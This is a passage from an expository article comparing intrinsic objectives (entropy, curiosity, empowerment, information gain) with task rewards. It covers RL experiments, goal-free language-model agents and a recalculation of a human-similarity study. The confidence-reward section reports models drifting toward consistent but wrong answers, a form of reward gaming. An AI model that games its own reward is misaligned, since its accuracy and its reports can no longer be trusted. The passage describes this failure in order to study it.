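An agent can pursue such an objective by ordinary reward learning if the reward changes as it learns. The method of Hazan and colleagues starts with any policy and repeats three steps. A program estimates how often the current mixture of policies visits each state. It then sets the reward of each state to the slope of the objective at that point, which for entropy is $-\ln d(s)$ plus a constant. Finally, it finds the best policy for this temporary reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. (The researchers add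 a small number inside the logarithm, because otherwise an unvisited state would have an infinite reward.)

In the two-room world, suppose the first policy spends 90% of its time on the left, and each new policy gets a weight of 0.1.

| Round | Share of time on the left | Reward, left | Reward, right | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | Stay on the right |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.66 | Stay on the right |
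| 5 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.89 | Stay on the right |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.76 | Stay on the right |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.65 | Stay on the left |

The less-visited room always has the higher reward, so the mixture moves towards an even split and then fluctuates around it. Smaller weights bring the mixture closer to an even split but require more rounds.

Zahavy and colleagues describe the process as a game between two players. One sets the rewards in response to past visits, and the other is a standard reward learner that tries to maximise them. If both play well enough, the average of the learner's policies approaches the best solution, and the error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Reward is "enough", as in their title, in the sense that any algorithm that solves the ordinary problem can be used as a component in solving the general one.

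The reward has to keep changing, though. At an even split both rooms have a reward of 0.69, so freezing the rewards there would leave the agent indifferent between the rooms. The goal is therefore expressed by the rule that updates the reward rather than by any single reward.

An agent using the mixture draws one policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. Nearly all the policies in this example settle in a single room, so a typical agent would spend its whole run in one room, and the visits would be even only on average over many runs. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) therefore studies a different objective, the entropy of the visits an agent actually makes in one run.

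The reward in skill discovery also changes as the skills change. A skill $z$ earns $\ln p(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)$ in state $s$, which is high when the skill is easy to identify from the state. With two equally frequent skills, the first earns 0.69 in a corner that only it visits. If the second starts going there equally often, both earn zero there. Zahavy and colleagues show that their rule for setting rewards produces this formula, but their guarantee doesn't apply because their proof covers minimising a convex function, and skill discovery maximises one.

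### Tasks that no reward on states and actions captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues begin with the designer's task and look for a reward that expresses it. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the same total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no reward on states and actions can express.

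One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always north, always south, always east and always west. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that it can end up on any square under any policy. If "always north" is one of the best policies, then going north must be a best action on every square. The same argument applies to the other three directions, so every action is a best action on every square, and a robot that moves at random earns as much reward as one that always moves in the same direction.

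Such tasks are common among randomly chosen ones. Abel and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. Sets were less likely to have a matching reward when their policies differed more from one another.

An efficient algorithm can determine whether a reward exists. A policy's total reward is a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by its visits, so requiring one policy's total to exceed another's gives a linear inequality. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. Standard software then either solves the inequalities or shows that they have no solution.

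Bowling and colleagues note that these limits apply to rewards on the same state space. If the grid robot's state also includes the direction it last chose, a reward of 1 for choosing that direction again expresses the task perfectly. Adding dimensions to the reward also avoids these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

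Switching from rewards to another language for goals can remove some limits but add others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards with formulas in temporal logic, which can state requirements such as "eventually reach the charger". These formulas can express some rankings of policies that no reward on states and actions can, but they can't express every ranking that such rewards can.

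### Beliefs as part of the state

Information gain isn't a reward on states of the world either, because it depends on what the agent has already learned. The robot gains no information from a second look at the card in the closed box, though the card is the same and the robot hasn't moved. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that intrinsic rewards, unlike ordinary reward functions, can depend on everything that has happened so far.

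The solution is to count the agent's belief as part of the state. Let $b$ be the robot's probability that the card is black. One look removes all its uncertainty, so the reward for looking is

$$r(b,\text{look}) = -b\ln b - (1-b)\ln(1-b)$$

This function never changes. It gives 0.69 when the robot has no idea, 0.50 when it is 80% sure and zero when it is certain. The robot can now maximise information gain as it would any other reward. *VIME* (2016) adds information gain at each step as an intrinsic reward.

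Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the objective of active inference in the same form, as a task reward plus information gain, both defined on beliefs. A task reward is linear in the belief. If the agent believes the card is black with probability $b$, and saying "black" earns 1 when the card is black, then saying "black" has expected reward $b$. An agent that will make the better of two guesses expects the larger of $b$ and $1-b$. This value is lowest when the agent is most uncertain, so the agent benefits from knowing more. Information gain, by contrast, is highest when the agent is most uncertain, because it then has the most to learn.

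An agent that pursues both may therefore neglect its task. A robot carrying a letter could stop at every unopened box on the way. Wei addresses this by scaling up the task rewards. If the designer multiplies them by 10, a look at the card is worth as much as 0.069 units of the original reward, and the robot will make only short detours.

An agent may also look for information without any bonus, for example when it is rewarded for naming the colour of a hidden card. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a reliable reward. Getting to a neighbouring bush takes energy, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future rewards, it checks the bush for food alone, because it can stay if the food is better and go back if it isn't. On this account, information is worth only the extra reward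 it leads to, so however much the caterpillar might learn from television, that information has no value unless it helps the caterpillar eat.

Many practical agents can't plan through their own future learning like this. Wei argues that information gain partly makes up for this, and proves that it lowers an upper limit on how much reward such an agent loses. Lowering that limit doesn't prove that the agent earns more. The proof also assumes that the agent gains at least 2 nats of information at every step, which is more than it would get from learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true.

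This translation makes the state space much larger. As *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) explains, a belief about which of $n$ states is the true one takes $n-1$ continuous numbers. One number is enough for the card, but a robot whose charger could be in any of 100 places needs 99. Even if every probability had to be a multiple of 10%, there would be about 43 trillion possible beliefs. When the agent does not know the environment's rules, its belief about them is usually too complex to compute exactly, and *VIME* names calculating information gain as the biggest practical obstacle.

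Storing the whole history instead of a belief is no easier. A robot that chooses among four directions has more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on histories are a reasonable target for learning.

Some moving rewards can be made fixed by adding a record of the past to the state. If an agent runs for a set number of steps, the designer can include a tally of its visits in the state and give the tally's entropy as a reward at the end. This doesn't work for the action entropy in the maximum occupancy principle, which depends on what the agent might have done. An agent that has turned left ten times in a row may have chosen each turn by tossing a coin, and a record of its turns can't rule that out. The designer would have to redefine the action so that the agent chooses a probability of turning left, then reward it with the entropy of the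 resulting distribution over turns.

### What each side can claim

Defenders of reward can claim that ordinary reward learning is enough, in principle, to pursue these intrinsic objectives if the state can include beliefs and records or the reward can change. That doesn't mean that assigning a number to each state of the world can express these objectives.

Some intrinsic objectives provably cannot be expressed as any fixed reward on states and actions. Reward learners can still be used to pursue them, as components of the methods of Hazan, Zahavy and their colleagues. This limit does not apply to every intrinsic objective. Potential empowerment assigns one number to each state of a given environment, so it is already an ordinary reward there.

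The idea of a single spectrum also has some support. In the family of objectives over visits, task rewards are the linear members, and divergence from a target is one of the nonlinear ones. Wei adds that when the agent observes the whole state and keeps updating its beliefs, active inference reduces to the distribution matching that Hafner and colleagues describe. However, only the linear members are equivalent to a fixed reward, so sharing a formula doesn't make the objectives interchangeable.

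The signals also differ in how much the designer fixes. The designer of a task reward decides what each outcome is worth, whereas information gain depends on the agent's experience as well as the designer's choice of formula, model and initial beliefs. The same formula can therefore send a robot to different doors in different buildings. A reward written to imitate it may not transfer between environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward expresses it in both.

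The intrinsic signal depends on what the robot remembers, unlike a reward for a lit lamp. Erasing the robot's memory doesn't change the lamp reward, but looking at a card the robot had already seen yields 0.69 nats of information again.

Some objectives can also be satisfied once and for all. If $b_t$ is the agent's belief after $t$ steps, the reductions in its uncertainty add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(H[b_{t-1}] - H[b_t]\big) = H[b_0] - H[b_T]$$

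The intermediate terms cancel, so the total can't exceed the uncertainty the agent started with. This holds only if the unknown stays fixed.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the effect with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. One agent got a bonus based on the number of different levers it had tried, which can't grow past 100. It tried more levers than an agent with no bonus, then settled on the rewarding one. Another agent got a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls. It kept leaving the rewarding lever for others, because that bonus disappears whenever the agent keeps pulling the same lever.

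A task reward can have an end point or continue indefinitely. Winning a chess game completes the task, but a robot rewarded for every minute that a lamp is lit never finishes.

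## What agents learn when they get no task reward

Researchers have two ways of testing whether an agent with only an intrinsic objective learns anything useful. They can train it without task reward and record the score it happens to earn, or they can give it a task afterwards and measure how much the earlier training helps.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The first large test came in 2018, when Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments. These were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with a learner on each side, two mazes and two simulated robots. The agents' only reward was their own prediction error:

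$$r_t = \|f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\|^2$$

$\phi$ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and $f$ is a neural network that learns to predict the next features from the current image and action. As the agent spends more time in a place, $f$ predicts better there and the reward falls, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere else.

The agents' performance depended on the choice of features. When $\phi$ left the image as raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. They did much better when $\phi$ was a network with fixed random weights, or when it used "inverse dynamics" features, which a network learns by predicting which action was taken between two images.

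The researchers also hid the end of each game from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent can score highly just by trying to make the game last. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the opening many times and could already predict it.

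Curious agents with inverse dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. In some games, curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. A curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down. An ant-like robot learned something like walking.

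Random play is a weak baseline, though, and the agents did not beat it in at least a quarter of the Atari games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse.

### Games that reward curiosity

In Breakout, curiosity can produce a good score. Each hit removes bricks and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. An agent looking for prediction errors therefore has to keep hitting the ball, which also earns it points.

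Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because game designers keep players curious by giving those who do well new scenery and new challenges. This is plausible, but people designed all 54 environments, so the experiment can't show how curiosity would do elsewhere. It would do badly at stacking identical plates, for example, because a robot would see almost the same thing after every success, while a dropped plate breaks differently each time. The walking robot is somewhat better evidence, because it got no reward for moving forward, but a robot that moves also has more to see than one that lies still.

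The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was a harder test because the player explores a building full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a different measure of novelty. One network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers. The second network's error is low on images like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the bonus.

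An agent trained on this bonus alone found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms in its best run. It also picked up keys, because they open doors to rooms it hasn't seen. In the best setting, four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point, above the average human player's 4,753. But the agents didn't keep their scores high, since they had no reason to repeat an action once its results became familiar.

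Agents that received both the game's reward and the bonus achieved the better-known result, an average score of 8,152. Agents trained on the game's reward alone averaged 2,497. The best agents trained on both often found 22 rooms, hardly more than the best run on the bonus alone. In this game, then, the bonus led agents to most of their discoveries, and the task reward made them keep using what they had found.

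This also depended on the game. In Pitfall!, another game with rare rewards, agents with both signals averaged −3, while people average 6,464. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus helped little with long-term plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, every door uses up a key, and the last room is behind two doors. To save keys for those two, the player must leave two easier doors shut. But opening the easier doors brings immediate novelty and reward, so the agents saved the keys only rarely and by luck.

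The agents also needed far more practice than a person would. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

### The noisy television

An agent can predict badly because it lacks experience, because events are random, because its model is too simple or lacks necessary information, or because training hasn't found the best version of the model. Only errors from lack of experience are a reason to explore. If the other errors persist, an agent rewarded for prediction error will keep seeking them out indefinitely.

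Suppose black counts as 0 and white as 1 on the random screen. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training. Inverse dynamics features are meant to filter out things unrelated to the agent's actions, so they could hardly filter out a television that the agent operated.

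Unreliable controls can trap a curious agent too, even without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers sometimes made the game repeat the agent's previous action. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than agents trained without a curiosity reward.

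One fix, proposed by Schmidhuber, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so the reward stops once the agent has learned the odds of what the random screen will show. However, this reward takes a lot of computation because the program has to measure how much each new observation changes the model.

Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so if a screen switches between two colours, the predictor soon learns both outputs and the agent gets little reward for watching. A screen full of static could still keep producing reward because it never shows the same image twice, unless the predictor learns to treat all static alike.

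Another fix is to train several predictors and reward the agent where they disagree. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this method and derives a connection between its objective and expected information gain. In an unfamiliar room, three predictors might give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.11. After enough time in front of the random screen, all three give 0.5. Each is still wrong every time, but they no longer disagree, so the agent gets no reward for staying. Information gain avoids the noisy television in this way, provided that the unknown is the odds of each colour and not which colour comes next.

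Empowerment has a similar problem. Belikov describes an agent that fixates on a switch with many settings. A reliable switch with 100 settings offers up to $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of empowerment at every step, while choosing among four directions offers at most 1.4. Belikov thinks all information-based rewards have such traps and that changing the agent probably can't remove them.

He suggests changing the environment by giving the agent limited energy. If its actions become unreliable when it is tired, its empowerment falls, and it has to leave the switch to recharge. He proposes this as an experiment and reports no results. The four-room simulation gives some reason to doubt that needing to recharge would make the agent explore new places, because the empowerment agent there needed food and still kept returning to the middle of one room.

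### The dark room

An agent that minimises surprise can succeed by staying in a dark room. Critics have raised this as an objection to the free energy principle, which holds that organisms minimise surprise.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what an animal expects. Suppose an animal's model gives food a probability of 0.9 at every step. In a dark room without food, its surprise is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3 nats per step. Outside, where it finds food nine times out of ten, its surprise averages only 0.33 nats per step, so an animal that minimizes surprise should leave the room.

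The reply works only because the expectation of food acts as a task reward. If the same animal expected food with a probability of 0.1 instead, it would be less surprised in the dark. The expectation also cannot come from experience alone, because after long enough in the room the animal would learn to expect darkness.

A second reply is that active inference agents also seek information. But once an agent knows what is outside the room, seeking information gives it no reason to leave, and its built-in expectations then determine where it stays.

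In some environments, an agent needs skill to keep surprise low. In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth and colleagues trained agents to seek familiar states. Without any task reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. An unattended Tetris board fills with new arrangements of blocks, so the agent has to clear rows to keep the board familiar.

An agent can learn to play a game by seeking novelty or by avoiding it, depending on the game. Curiosity can teach it to play Breakout, where playing well reveals new patterns. Tetris produces new patterns when the agent plays badly, so there it can learn by avoiding them.

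### Learning first and getting a task later

A score that an agent earns by accident is weak evidence of what it could do if given a task. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* addresses this with Plan2Explore, an agent that explores without rewards and learns a world model, which it can then use for tasks that weren't specified while it explored. When a task arrives, the agent uses the task's reward function to label the experience it has already collected, and practises inside its model. In a "zero-shot" test, it takes no further steps in the real environment before the test, and in a "few-shot" test it takes a small number.

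The tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking and balancing. Plan2Explore had the best zero-shot results of any method at the time. On some tasks it was competitive with Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward throughout training, and with a little practice it eventually matched or outperformed Dreamer. These results are better evidence of general competence than a game score, because one period of exploration served many tasks. However, the tasks mostly require controlling a single body in a small space, where an agent can try most kinds of movement, and an agent exploring a city would leave far more untried.

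More recent "behavioural foundation models" skip the practice as well. They rely on the fact that, under an ordinary reward, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state. Suppose a robot has learned one policy that keeps it by the door 60% of the time and by the chair 40%, and another that keeps it by the door 10% of the time and by the chair 90%. If the reward is then 1 for each step by the chair, the policies are worth 0.4 and 0.9 per step, and the robot can choose the second at once. The actual models learn a compressed description of the visits for a whole family of policies, then use the new reward to calculate which policy to follow.

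In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body. Without further training, it could imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a new reward, and it performed competitively with methods trained for the particular task. The researchers used no task rewards in training, but they supplemented the intrinsic objective with recordings of human movement and trained the model to stay close to them. The recordings had no task labels, but they gave the model information about which of the many possible movements were worth learning.

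### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to maths problems, which requires someone to know the answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues replaced this reward with the model's own confidence.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers' reward was the KL divergence from an even distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split would get a reward of zero and a 90–10 split would get 0.51 nats. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model that is 90% sure of a wrong token gets as much as one that is 90% sure of the right token.

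On maths benchmarks, the method roughly matched training on correct answers, and it carried over better to writing code. The method can work because models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so training makes a model rely more on ways of reasoning that already tend to give it right answers. People still supplied the task, however, by choosing the maths problems.

Later experiments found that the gains may not last. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards based on a model's own certainty and found that they helped at first, but that longer training left models worse than they started. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested a related reward, given when a model's answer matches the one it gives most often over repeated attempts at the same problem. Accuracy rose at first, in some cases about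 as fast as when correct answers were used for training, but the model eventually learned to favour consistent answers over correct ones.

A model rewarded for its own confidence can fail in the same way as an agent that minimizes surprise by staying in a dark room. It can answer "1" to every question and be completely consistent and confident. Confidence rewards are useful only while the model's confidence depends on whether its answers are correct, and training on them gradually weakens that connection.

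### Language-model agents with no goal

Developers can also give a trained language model some tools, assign it no task and see what it does. The agent no longer learns from a reward, so its behaviour depends on its earlier training, its instructions and its surroundings.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told Qwen3-4B, a small model that could read and write files, to be curious and set its own tasks. Over repeated runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models learn from. It examined its files only when told to explore, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. It also repeated tasks when it forgot to record them as done. These are informal observations of one small model, but they show that telling a model to be curious doesn't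 by itself produce varied behaviour.

A much more capable model did better in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents read text descriptions of their surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but gave them no task. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the conversation, so an agent kept only what it had written in its files.

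The agents built towers, climbed, bowled the rock at rows of cubes and ran small physics experiments. One agent made a different picture out of cubes every hour for 25 hours. The researchers argue that this behaviour has the outward signs of play, such as self-made rules and repetition with variation, but they leave open whether the agents enjoy anything.

They then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents that were new to the island.

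| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest platform | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto that platform from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The improvement came from the agents' notes, since the model hadn't changed. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, the agent built two towers instead of about six, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same.

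Notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a platform in its 30 hours or in the tests. Another believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this belief.

The experiment shows that a capable agent can learn useful things without a task. It is weaker evidence for the view that intrinsic motivation comes first, because no intrinsic objective guided the agents on the island. They arrived with abilities the model had acquired from human writing and later training, and what they did seems to reflect that training. Five agents without the description of a curious character took up about as wide a range of activities as those with it. Agents based on two other models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, had the full description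 and did much less. Cloos and colleagues didn't compare 30 hours of free activity with 30 hours of practice on a task, so the results don't show which is the better use of time.

Other researchers have added pressure to survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents have no assigned objective, but they need energy and have limited lifespans, and the texts they write outlast them. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government. Like the island agents, though, these models were trained on many texts about how people organise themselves, so such behaviour may be partly imitation.

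The island also suited curious agents. Its designers supplied stackable objects and platforms to climb, and they hid the trick with the rock to see whether agents would find it. In the tests, agents then had to build towers and put objects on high places. An agent that spent its 30 hours trying whatever was on the island was therefore likely to practise the skills being tested, much as a curious Breakout player collects points.

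Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this, because an AI coding assistant had added the rule when it wrote the program. When the researchers deleted the technique from one agent's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest platform, up from 60 seconds.

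## A comparison of agents with human players in four games

An agent can score well in a game without playing as a person would, so Matusch and colleagues recorded agents in four games and measured how much each agent's experience overlapped with that of human players. They also examined which objective best predicted the overlap. They presented the work in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and released their recordings and code.

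### How the comparison worked

Three of the games, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, were from Atari. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fights off sharks and rescues divers. The fourth game was the Minecraft task that rewards players for collecting wood.

Seven agents played the Atari games. One always chose the action that does nothing, and another chose actions at random. A third learned from the task reward alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The other four used PPO with a curiosity reward. Two got the ICM reward, which is the error in predicting features of the next image, and two got the reward from random network distillation (RND). In each pair, one agent learned from the curiosity reward alone and the other also received the task reward.

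Each agent played 100 million frames of each Atari game. Minecraft runs more slowly, so the researchers left out both ICM agents there and recorded 12 million frames from each of the other five. This gave them 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion time steps.

To make the calculations manageable, they shrank every image to 8 × 8 cells and reduced each cell to one of four grey levels. Two images counted as the same only if all 64 cells matched. Human similarity is then

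$$S = \frac{\text{number of different images that both the agent and the humans saw}}{\text{number of different images that either saw}}$$

A score of 1 would mean the agent and the humans saw the same set of images. The measure doesn't account for the order of the images, how often each appeared, or the players' actions. The researchers left out actions because the game sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose, which didn't happen to the human players.

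For each pairing, the researchers also calculated the average task reward per step and the three intrinsic objectives. They measured realised empowerment over one step, and information gain about which image follows each combination of image and action.

### The published result

The main result is a set of Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

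| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

All three intrinsic objectives correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. Input entropy and information gain also predict human similarity better than task reward does, but empowerment does not. Matusch and colleagues recommend intrinsic objectives over task rewards for building general agents that behave like human players.

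Each combined figure is the average of the four games' correlations, weighted by the number of agents in each game. For input entropy, this is (7 × 0.96 + 7 × 0.89 + 7 × 0.83 + 5 × 0.89) / 26, or 0.89. The correlation between task reward and human similarity varies much more between games. It is 0.74 in Breakout, 0.37 in Seaquest, 0.69 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.96 in Minecraft, where it is higher than the correlations for all three intrinsic objectives.

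The combined correlations are statistically significant, meaning that correlations this strong would be unlikely if the quantities were unrelated. The recommendation depends on 0.89 being reliably higher than 0.67, which the paper doesn't test. The researchers treat the correlations within single games as exploratory because each comes from only five or seven agents.

### Overlap rewards coverage

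An agent can get a higher similarity score just by seeing more. Suppose the human players saw 100 different images. One agent sees 10 images, all of them among the 100, and scores 10/100. Another sees 1,000 images, including all 100, and scores 100/1,000. Both get 0.1, although the human players never saw 900 of the second agent's images.

More generally, new images raise an agent's score whenever the ratio of human to non-human images among them is higher than its current score. Scores in Seaquest are around 0.003, so an agent there can raise its score by finding one human image for every 300 others. Input entropy also tends to rise with the number of different images, so some of the correlation of 0.89 may arise because both measures reflect how many different images an agent sees.

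The Breakout scores have another problem. The highest input entropy there is 16.64 nats, which requires at least $e^{16.64}$, or about 17 million, different images. The human recordings for each Atari game contain only about 250,000 frames, so the overlap could be at most 0.015, but the published value is 0.035. Perhaps the entropies are in bits, which would leave the correlations unchanged, or perhaps the similarity scores come from a different amount of data.

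Matusch and colleagues also measured human similarity using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. With this measure, the correlation falls to 0.77 for input entropy, 0.67 for information gain, and 0.26 for task reward, and stays at 0.66 for empowerment.

This supports the researchers' ranking, since all three intrinsic objectives are now well ahead of task reward. It also gives a reason to be careful with the numbers, because the overlap score correlates more strongly with input entropy than with the other measure of human similarity (0.78).

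The correlation between information gain and human similarity depends even more on how information gain is calculated. The researchers represented an agent's knowledge as a belief about which image comes next, and updated this belief only the first time each transition occurred. When they updated it every time, the correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.36. Two simpler formulas, one adding up the logarithms of the counts and the other their square roots, both gave 0.84.

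Counting each transition once is reasonable because in over 80% of cases, an image and an action always led to the same next image, so seeing the result once was enough to learn it. But the paper also describes this version as "more effective" in practice, which suggests that the results influenced the choice. Counting only new transitions also makes information gain very similar to coverage, and information gain correlates at 0.95 with input entropy. In Minecraft, the random agent scored highest on both, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. According to the paper, this agent's information gain would probably be lower if images were grouped by what they show.

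### Leaving out the agent that does nothing

The agent that does nothing strongly influences these correlations. In Montezuma's Revenge, its input entropy was 1.90 nats, while the other six agents' ranged from 7.11 to 8.44. A single point so far from the others can produce a high correlation even if the rest show no pattern.

Matusch and colleagues deliberately included this agent as an extreme, and it reveals a weakness of task reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that does nothing and the random agent earn almost the same reward, 0 and 0.0003 per step, though the random agent sees far more of what people see. But a designer choosing an objective already knows that the agent should do something, so it is more useful to compare agents that act.

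The paper doesn't give the correlations for these agents alone. The following recalculation is independent of the paper's own analysis and uses the values in its appendix. For Montezuma's Revenge, they are:

| Agent | Similarity × 10,000 | Input entropy | Task reward | Product for entropy | Product for reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69 | 7.18 | 0.0003 | 3.95 | 9.80 |
| ICM alone | 63 | 7.91 | 0 | −6.01 | 15.32 |
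| RND alone | 81 | 8.44 | 0.22 | 1.18 | −0.94 |
| PPO | 70 | 7.18 | 0.0003 | 3.64 | 8.88 |
| ICM and task reward | 75 | 7.11 | 1.06 | 2.07 | −0.67 |
| RND and task reward | 120 | 7.49 | 4.24 | −2.33 | 133.83 |

Each product multiplies the agent's distance from the average similarity, 79.7, by its distance from the average entropy, 7.55, or from the average reward, 0.92. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together:

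$$r_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2135 \times 1.40}} \approx 0.05, \qquad r_{\text{reward}} = \frac{166.2}{\sqrt{2135 \times 14.06}} \approx 0.96$$

The same calculation for all three Atari games gives these correlations with human similarity, with the published figure first and the figure for the six remaining agents second:

| Objective | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
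| Input entropy | 0.96 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.62 | 0.83 → 0.05 |
| Information gain | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.65 → −0.08 |
| Empowerment | 0.93 → 0.32 | 0.44 → −0.74 | 0.56 → −0.45 |
| Task reward | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.07 | 0.69 → 0.96 |

Input entropy still correlates more strongly with human similarity than task reward does in Breakout and Seaquest, but in Montezuma's Revenge it has almost no correlation. Averaged over the three games, its correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.49, while that of task reward barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.57. The correlation for empowerment falls from 0.64 to −0.29. Empowerment does worst in Seaquest, where PPO had the highest empowerment and the lowest human similarity of the six agents.

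These new figures are fragile too. With only six agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the twelve do: information gain in Breakout and task reward in Montezuma's Revenge. The second falls to about 0.45 without one agent, RND with task reward. Input entropy's lead in Seaquest also depends on one agent, PPO. Without PPO, the correlations are about 0.42 for input entropy and 0.48 for task reward.

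The Minecraft results are inconclusive because only four agents remain, and their similarity scores round to 0.00003 or 0.00004 in the table. None of the four had learned much about chopping wood, either. The random agent earned a reward of 0.0012 per step, and the best of the others earned 0.0013.

So the published ranking is not a reliable guide to which objective best matches human play among agents that act. The opposite ranking isn't established either, because adding or removing one agent can reverse the order.

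### The human players had a task

Matusch and colleagues point out that their human datasets are fairly small. Each Atari game has about 250,000 frames, or about three and a half hours of play at 20 frames per second, and Minecraft has about 460,000. They also say it is unclear what instructions the players received, which could affect how much the players focused on the obvious task.

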